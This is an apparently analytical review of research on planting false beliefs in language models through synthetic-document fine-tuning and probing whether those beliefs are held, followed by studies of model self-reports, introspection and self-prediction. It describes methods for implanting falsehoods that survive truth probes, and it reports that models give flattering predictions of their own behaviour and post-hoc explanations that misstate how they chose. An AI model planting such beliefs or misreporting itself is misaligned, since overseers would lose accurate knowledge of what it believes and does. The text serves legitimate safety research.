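Slocum and colleagues tested the second part of belief depth by challenging the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text containing the planted fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted and edited models often gave up the planted fact, while most of the fine-tuned models kept it. Egregious facts again held up least well.

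Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted answers. The researchers planted six false facts, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F, in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They varied the length of that reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forcing it to use a set number of tokens. In one reply about the cake, the model noted that 350°F was common advice, weighed the two temperatures and chose 450°F. Across the experiments, it switched between the planted and true answers during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. The longest reasoning was only about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model repeated itself, so the result may not apply to models that can reason usefully for much longer.

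A system can keep its answer without having a good reason to, as the two short programs that ignored every objection showed. Some of the arguments in these debates were also weak. In the published conversation about Kansas, Claude objected that a vote of 52 to 48 percent was too narrow to change the law at once. But 52 percent is enough to pass an amendment, so this objection gave a model no reason to change its answer. Faced with similar objections, the prompted model eventually apologised for a story that didn't make sense.

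A better test gives the model evidence. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model saw what looked like the result of its own web search, containing a detailed description of the truth. It then gave up the planted fact much more often than it did when someone argued with it. A model that repeated the planted fact regardless of evidence wouldn't have done this. But when the original model saw a similar result supporting the falsehood, it generally moved about as far toward the falsehood, although it had the right answer in its weights. Both models apparently give a web page more weight than Bayes's rule would. In this respect the planted fact behaves much like the facts the model learned in pretraining.

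The way the models acquired the facts is more troubling, because warnings that the documents were false often had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models could tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet training still planted the subtle and pre-cutoff facts almost as well as before, and only the egregious ones took hold less well. It also made no difference whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, fictional ones or none. A teacher who read 40,000 reports that the capital of France had moved, each marked as a fabrication, wouldn't change her lessons. Evidently, a model can use a fact like knowledge in later tasks even though it learned the fact without weighing the source.

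### Using a law and rejecting it

In the planted version of Newton's law, gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth. After fine-tuning, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law influenced its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

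One explanation is that the model had stored two answers, the cube for physics problems and the square for requests for criticism. In that case neither answer would be much like knowledge, since each would depend on the form of the request.

The request for criticism was also evidence, though, because it told the model that the text contained something false. Suppose a text makes ten claims. The model gives the inverse-cube law a probability of 0.7 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.99, and it then learns that exactly one claim is false. The chance that the false one is the law is

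(0.3 × 0.99⁹) / (0.3 × 0.99⁹ + 9 × 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸) ≈ 0.825

The probability that the law is true therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.175. A model with a single, fairly weak belief could use the law in one conversation and reject it in another without inconsistency.

A further test counts somewhat against this. The researchers showed models full descriptions of the false world and the real one and asked which was right. Models trained on egregious falsehoods often chose the real one. With a steady confidence of 0.7 in the planted fact, they should have chosen the false one, unless something in the descriptions lowered that confidence. It looks more as if the models held both versions and their answers depended on which one the question brought up. Schwitzgebel's driver, who says the bridge is closed and sets off towards it anyway, is a similar in-between case.

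One could distinguish between the explanations by asking the model to criticise a text that contains the inverse-cube law and also says that the Moon is larger than the Earth. A model that only picks out the most likely error should choose the claim about the Moon and might not object to the law. If it rejects the law as well, the request for criticism has probably elicited the older answer.

The difficulty of planting this law may be a sign that the model combines its information instead of storing a list of phrases. Under an inverse-cube law, the slightest disturbance would send the Earth spiralling into the Sun or away from it, so the law conflicts with almost everything else in an astronomy book. A list of phrases could still include it easily, but a model that combines its information should have more difficulty, because the new law leads to wrong answers about subjects that the documents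 never mentioned. Another possible explanation is that the model has read the true law many thousands of times. Both explanations predict that planting would work better the more probable the planted answer was under the original model, and this probability did account for nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests.

### What the probes pick up

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of truth probe to measure the third part of belief depth. They trained the ordinary kind on simple questions about categories, such as whether something is a company or a plant, and applied it to answers about the planted facts. A planted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most facts passed, but the egregious group, which includes the cake fact, did badly here too.

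Facts given in the prompt passed this test about as well as facts trained into the weights, even though the prompted models easily abandoned them in conversation. An ordinary truth probe may therefore detect what the model is treating as true for the moment, as it might in the game where Lyon is the capital of France. When the researchers told the models to distrust what they had been taught, the probe's readings fell further for the prompted models than for the fine-tuned ones, which fits the difference in how the two groups behaved.

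The stricter probe was designed to detect the planted falsehoods. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with each statement labeled by whether it was actually true, and tested it on the one left out. If a single direction separated planted falsehoods from true statements, this procedure had a good chance of finding it. The probe detected most of the false facts, including the egregious ones, but failed on all the post-cutoff facts and on three of the five pre-cutoff facts, which were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge.

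The failures are the more impressive half of this result, but the post-cutoff facts are an easy case. The model had read nothing about those events, so it had no older answer that conflicted with the planted one. The paper's list of false post-cutoff facts also includes a real event, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers. The three pre-cutoff facts are better evidence because the model's original training text contradicted them, but three facts in one small model are still not many.

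Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected the style of the training documents. Machine-written documents have odd patterns, such as the 439,000 mentions of a "Sarah Chen" that Højmark and Scheurer counted in theirs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on five false facts, including the one about the cake, and found that such training biases a model's activations towards the planted subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the bias. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar bias even when their models processed ordinary web pages on other subjects.

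The researchers had planted the 20 true facts to guard against this, since a probe that merely detected planting would have classified those as false too. When they left the true facts out of the probe's training, it detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods, which is consistent with planting leaving its own traces. But the precaution may not have been enough. When the researchers broke the probe's direction into simpler components, they found that some responded to how normal or unsurprising a statement sounded. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe could have learned to treat "surprising" as "false". If it did, its success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the planted facts.

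### Whose belief is it?

A chatbot answers in character as a helpful assistant. The underlying model might represent a claim as false and still assert it because it predicts that the assistant would. This would differ from a learned reflex, because the model would have to combine information about the claim with information about the character. An observer who took the assertion as the model's belief would be wrongly attributing the character's belief to it.

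*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by planting false beliefs about the character. One set of about 20,000 documents described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that a certain enzyme works without lipoic acid. The researchers then asked about the enzyme, telling the model in some conversations that it was Qwen3 and in others that it was Claude. The model should make the mistake only as Qwen3 if it is just predicting its character, and should answer correctly under both names if it is using all its information to be helpful.

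The model made the mistake more often under the name Qwen3 than under the name Claude or no name, and most often when told to play Qwen3 as well as it could. But the effect was moderate, and it was much weaker when the mistake could hurt somebody, as with a false claim that a toxic gas forms only at high temperatures. Putting the documents in the prompt did not produce the effect. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For example, after training on the claim that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall is visible from space, the model repeated the error as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen3.

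The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard this as a negative result, in which the model mostly behaves as if it were the character. Even the moderate effect may instead arise because a model told that it is Qwen3 takes this as a request to act as the documents describe. The researchers suggest training the model to identify as a particular character and then testing it without telling it which character it is.

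Slocum and colleagues compared believing with acting more directly in their experiments on belief depth. They trained one model on conversations that included an instruction saying that the planted facts were false and that the model must pretend otherwise. They trained another on conversations without the instruction. The assistant's replies supported the falsehoods in both sets. When the researchers tested both models without the instruction, the first gave the true answers and the second gave the planted ones. Training on much the same replies therefore had different effects, depending on whether the model was told to pretend during training.

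Another test compared a fine-tuned model with the original model, which was told to pretend the planted facts were true, in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. When the facts were subtle or dated from before the training cutoff, the pretending model gave the planted answers much less often than the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model had also been pretending, it should have abandoned those answers as readily.

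### A tag that makes anything true

Planting facts one at a time is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing a tag containing the relevant fact before each document. Then they tested the model with new facts in the tag. For example, they wrote in the tag that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

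An answer counted as a success if it agreed with the planted fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model scored close to 25 comparison models that had each learned a single fact from 10,000 documents. It did worse than they did on practical tasks, and it conceded more often when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong. Facts from after the cutoff, which had been the easiest to plant through documents, were difficult to plant with this method because the model tended to attribute them to its prompt.

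This way of counting penalises a model for mentioning where its information came from, though good reasoners keep track of their sources. When the teacher hears that the capital has moved, remembering where the news came from helps her judge it. A model that says "according to the facts provided" may be using the information well. The count suits Sutradhar and Roger's test of how a model behaves when it mistakes a false situation for a real one, but a high score partly reflects a loss of information about sources.

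They also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the activations. These words came up when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they came up no more often for what it was trained to say than for true facts, and the same was true of the single-fact models. This is good evidence that the trained model wasn't internally marking the claim as false, although the test would miss a mark that doesn't correspond to any of these words.

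Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without citing the prompt. Scores rose on most tests and nearly matched those of the single-fact models on some. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of success, so the model may have learned not to mention the tag without believing the fact any more deeply. They warn that this training makes their behavioural results harder to trust.

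Fine-tuning a model on a single false fact can also affect how it treats claims nobody planted. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including made-up ones such as a substance called orrenite. The single-fact models had lost much of the original model's ability to tell the difference, while the model trained with tags kept most of it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* similarly reports that teaching a model one new fact made it more confident about other facts it had never learned, without making it more accurate. Models may therefore accept planted facts partly because they have become readier to accept claims in general. Experimenters could measure this by asking each trained model about a few false claims that appeared in none of its training documents.

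## A hard case: what models are trained to say about themselves

If a user asks a chatbot whether it is happy, it may answer, "As an AI, I have no feelings." Developers often train models to give such answers, but researchers have no agreed way to check whether they are true. This makes self-reports harder to study than a planted falsehood, such as a wrong oven temperature, where researchers know the correct answer.

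Why a model says it has no feelings is a separate question from whether it is conscious. A question about feelings may simply trigger the wording, which would make the answer a learned reflex. Alternatively, the model may have learned that language models have no feelings, much as it learned that penguins can't fly, and apply this to itself because it has also learned that it is a language model. It would then be using represented information, true or false, without examining its own internal state. Or the answer may depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different answer.

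A model's claim to have feelings can come from the same sources. Models learn from text written by people, nearly all of whom believe they are conscious, so a model may write as if it were conscious too unless training discourages it. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) cites an earlier study of models with 52 billion weights. Even before fine-tuning, these models agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" more consistently than with any of the political or philosophical views tested.

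### One model, two answers

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations, about 40 for each model. Each conversation has three turns:

1. The model says which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment.
2. It writes a response to that prompt.
3. It describes the "texture or quality" of its thinking during the task and rates it on 16 scales from 1 to 10, such as cool to warm.

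Another language model judged the replies and found a denial in 11.4 percent of first turns and 18.0 percent of surveys. Models that denied having preferences in the first turn were about four to six times as likely to deny experience in the survey.

Denial rates varied widely between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied in 82 to 95 percent of cases in both turns, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever did. Differences this large probably reflect what each developer rewarded in fine-tuning, since the models have broadly similar designs and learn from similar text.

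Some models changed their answers within a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5 percent of first turns but denied experience in 85 percent of surveys. The survey's vocabulary could be triggering a reflex, but the two turns are also about different things. A system could have preferences, in the sense that it reliably picks some prompts over others, without experiencing the picking, so the two answers wouldn't contradict each other.

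DeTure argues that training has suppressed only the vocabulary of consciousness, because models that denied having preferences still chose prompts about thresholds, lost libraries and erased memories. This is weak evidence, since the models were asked for creative writing prompts, and the analysis of themes covered only 100 prompts, all from conversations in which the model made such a denial. Models that denied having preferences also chose prompts about consciousness less often than those that didn't (31 versus 53 percent).

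DeTure also warns that a model trained to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report on anything else. That argument holds only if the model's denials are false, and DeTure accepts that the benchmark measures whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

### Focusing on focus

Berg and colleagues found that prompting could get models to report subjective experience instead of denying it. They told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focus, stay with the present state and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". Then they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Five of the models reported an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did so in 96 and 66 percent of trials.

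In the comparison conditions, the models wrote about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the question. Six of them then reported an experience in at most 2 percent of trials. The exception, Claude Opus 4, reported one in every trial when it went straight to the question and in 82 percent of trials after writing about Rome.

The standard denial starts with something like "As an AI language model", which is close to the kind of explanation the prompt had just forbidden. None of the comparison prompts forbade it. The affirmations may therefore show only that the models followed instructions. A better comparison would also forbid third-person explanations, but have the model concentrate on something other than itself, such as a river.

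Berg and colleagues then used Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the affirmations were roleplay. They relied on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many components called features. They selected features linked to deception and roleplay, then steered the model by suppressing or amplifying several at once. After the prompt about focus, Llama generated claims of being conscious in 96 percent of trials with the features suppressed and 16 percent with them amplified.

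If the affirmations were roleplay, amplifying these features should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the models may be roleplaying when they *deny* experience. In support, they report that on 817 factual questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Llama scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

The experiment counts against a fixed reflex in Llama, because the answer depended on internal features that also affect its answers on other subjects. It is less clear that suppressing those features made the model more honest. The gap in truthfulness may be largely because amplifying deception made the factual answers worse. When the researchers suppressed the features without the prompt about focus, Llama never claimed an experience. If it had been hiding a standing belief that it is conscious, suppression should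 have revealed it there too. Berg and colleagues could reply that the model has something to report only while it focuses on itself, but the result fits equally well with the explanation that the prompt elicits a certain style of writing.

Berg and colleagues also asked the seven models for five adjectives to describe their current state. The lists were more alike after the prompt about focus than in the other conditions, with an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.628 after the prompt about Roman history. They see this as a sign that independently trained models settle into a shared state. But the difference is small, and all these models were presumably trained on a great deal of similar writing about meditation.

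### Do the denials conflict with anything inside?

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for a hidden belief more directly. They asked models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters roughly 50 yes-or-no questions about consciousness, posing each one about humans, language models in general and the model itself. They then applied truth probes to the models' activations.

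They trained the probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To keep a probe from merely predicting the model's next word, they included copies of these questions in which the model had instructions always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No". The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the questions about consciousness, were:

| Question about | Model's probability of "Yes" | Probe's probability that "Yes" is true |
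|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Language models in general | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The model itself | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The probe in the table was an ordinary linear one. When the researchers instructed the model to answer "Yes", it did, but this probe's reading for claims about the model's own consciousness stayed below 0.35. In one chain of reasoning, the model wrote that it had to say "Yes" even if that wasn't factually correct. Readings from two other kinds of probe mostly matched the forced answer, which makes those probes poor measures of belief here. Their readings had also contradicted the model's denials when the questions were negated, so Kaiser and Enderby claim only that they found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

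A bare reflex would not explain these results well, because the model gave different answers for humans and for itself, and internally it still marked the denial as true even when it output the opposite. But the numbers for the model itself are close to those for language models in general, as one would expect if it were applying a general claim about AI to itself.

The probe also doesn't show that the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts that a probe couldn't distinguish from genuine knowledge, so a denial that developers had trained into a model could pass the same test even if it were false. Kaiser and Enderby treat their results as some evidence against consciousness in these models, but they concede that a system can be truthful without accurate self-knowledge, which their inference requires.

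The form of the question also matters. DeTure recorded almost no denials from Llama models, but when Kaiser and Enderby asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it was conscious, it gave "Yes" an average probability of only 0.23. A yes-or-no question allows a plain denial, whereas even the lowest rating on a scale from cool to warm describes an experience.

This study and the one by Berg and colleagues measured different things, though their results seem to contradict each other. Berg and colleagues changed what a model said without checking whether it internally marked the new answer as true. Kaiser and Enderby checked the marking but used neither the prompt about focus nor the suppression. They suggest that the "deception" features may track compliance with fine-tuning, in which case suppressing them would give the model a new belief instead of exposing one it already had. They also suggest that a model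 may need the prompt about focus to get into a state that it would interpret as experience.

Applying the probes during the steering experiment would help to decide between these explanations. After the prompt about focus, the probe's verdict on "I am conscious" should be:

| What the features control | While the model denies it (features amplified) | While the model affirms it (features suppressed) |
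|---|---|---|
| Whether the model lies | True | True |
| What the model treats as true | False | True |
| Only what the model says | False | False |

Steering changes the activations that the probe reads, so the researchers would also have to check that the probe still worked on questions with settled answers under the same steering. Even a clear result would show only what the model treats as true, which might be the belief of the assistant character it plays. It would not show whether the model has experiences.

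### Inserted thoughts

Self-reports are easier to assess when researchers have created the state the model is supposed to report. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Steering the model along the resulting direction in a later conversation amounts to inserting the concept of bread. He told the model that he might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

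Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with an insertion. To succeed, it had to report an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect one. The insertions didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the successes. In one failed trial, after an insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

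Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through the model reading its own earlier words. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, but he has only indirect evidence that models do this. The models often added details that may be invented, such as that the thought felt intrusive.

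He also tested whether models recognise their own words. When he put an out-of-place "bread" into a model's reply, the model called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier activations, even though the inserted concept had made that record false.

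In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 54 percent of insertions at the best layer, but it correctly named at most 14 percent of the concepts at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". The model seems to have detected an anomaly and then guessed a typical noun, much as people sometimes make up explanations for their own behaviour. At one setting, insertions also made it say in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported inserted thoughts more often.

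Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect insertions specifically. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as inserted thoughts. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from inserted thoughts.

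Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would often be right and would depend on the internal state, but they would still be a reflex triggered by an internal cue. To show more than a reflex, a model would have to use the information in other ways, for instance by discounting an answer it had given while the insertion was active. The confusion between prompts and insertions is less damaging, since someone can notice that her thoughts keep returning to bread without knowing whether an advertisement or a drug is responsible. Singh and colleagues accept this point. They also couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

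In the insertion experiments, researchers can also trace the cause of a model's denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that produce a default "No" when somebody asks about inserted thoughts. Other features respond to the insertion and can switch this default off. The version of Gemma without fine-tuning reported an insertion about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In the open model OLMo, the ability to tell the two cases apart appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The default is therefore something like a learned reflex that internal evidence can override.

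Often the evidence isn't strong enough. When the researchers weakened Gemma's general tendency to refuse requests, it detected many more insertions, with only a modest rise in false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern. When their models answered "no" despite an insertion, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an insertion, but later layers reversed this.

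Suppose a model says "yes" to 20 percent of insertions and never says it otherwise, and the researchers insert a thought in half of the trials. A "yes" then proves that there was an insertion. After a "no", the probability of an insertion is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

A denial lowers the probability that a thought was inserted only from 0.5 to 0.44, even though this model has some access to its own state. A trained denial of feelings could be similarly uninformative. But the researchers could measure this for thoughts because they knew which ones they had inserted, and the same test isn't possible for feelings because nobody can insert one and be sure that it is there.

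### Predicting its own behaviour

Experimenters can also check a model's statements about what it would do. If a model claims that it wouldn't abandon a correct answer under pressure, they can apply pressure and count how often it does. But a correct prediction may come from general information about chatbots. The dispute is over *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that a model has and an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should describe its own state better than another model that has seen the same prompt and output.

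*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports mixed results. In its best-known positive example, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

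Two studies reach opposite conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped an observer predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

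In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test, covering nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. They tested small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured how often a model showed each behaviour in various situations and correlated these rates with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

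| Who the question was about | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each answering about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about *themselves* predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Self-knowledge could have helped, because the models behaved very differently from one another in some of the tests. The leading models showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the predictions more flattering. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure on any subject, but it did.

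These studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. As Singh and colleagues point out about Binder's result, a model can predict its answer to a single question by, in effect, working out the answer and reporting it. Predicting how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations is harder because, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest, no single run of the network contains that information. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

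The evidence for privileged access is weakest for general claims a model makes about itself, such as "I have no feelings." In the models that Kaiser and Enderby tested, this denial seems most likely to come from represented information about AI systems, in wording that fine-tuning has made habitual. An experimenter could check this by describing an invented kind of AI in the prompt, including what its makers have discovered about its experiences. If a model's answers about the invented system follow the description, and its answers about itself change when the experimenter tells it that it is that system, the answers rest on information it can combine with other information. If it repeats its usual denial in every case, the denial looks much more like a reflex.

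### Refusals and their reasons

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" raises the same question. Researchers have found that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a reply, as we would expect if the refusal were partly a trained phrase. But a model can open with a habitual phrase and still represent a reason for it.

The reason a model gives afterwards for its answer is poor evidence of how it chose that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the examples in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. Models picked up the pattern and chose the first answer, but when asked to explain their choice, they generally gave other reasons.

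Changing the reason and the wording separately is more informative. Suppose a model refuses to help a user read a colleague's private messages. If it refuses because the colleague hasn't agreed, it should help the user search his own private messages, even though the request contains the same words. It should also refuse to set up a rule that secretly forwards her whole inbox to him, even though that request never mentions private messages. And if he asks it to draft an office email policy, it should include some protection against such forwarding without being reminded. A model with only a reflex tied to the phrase "private messages" would refuse the harmless search, set up the forwarding and leave the protection out of the policy.
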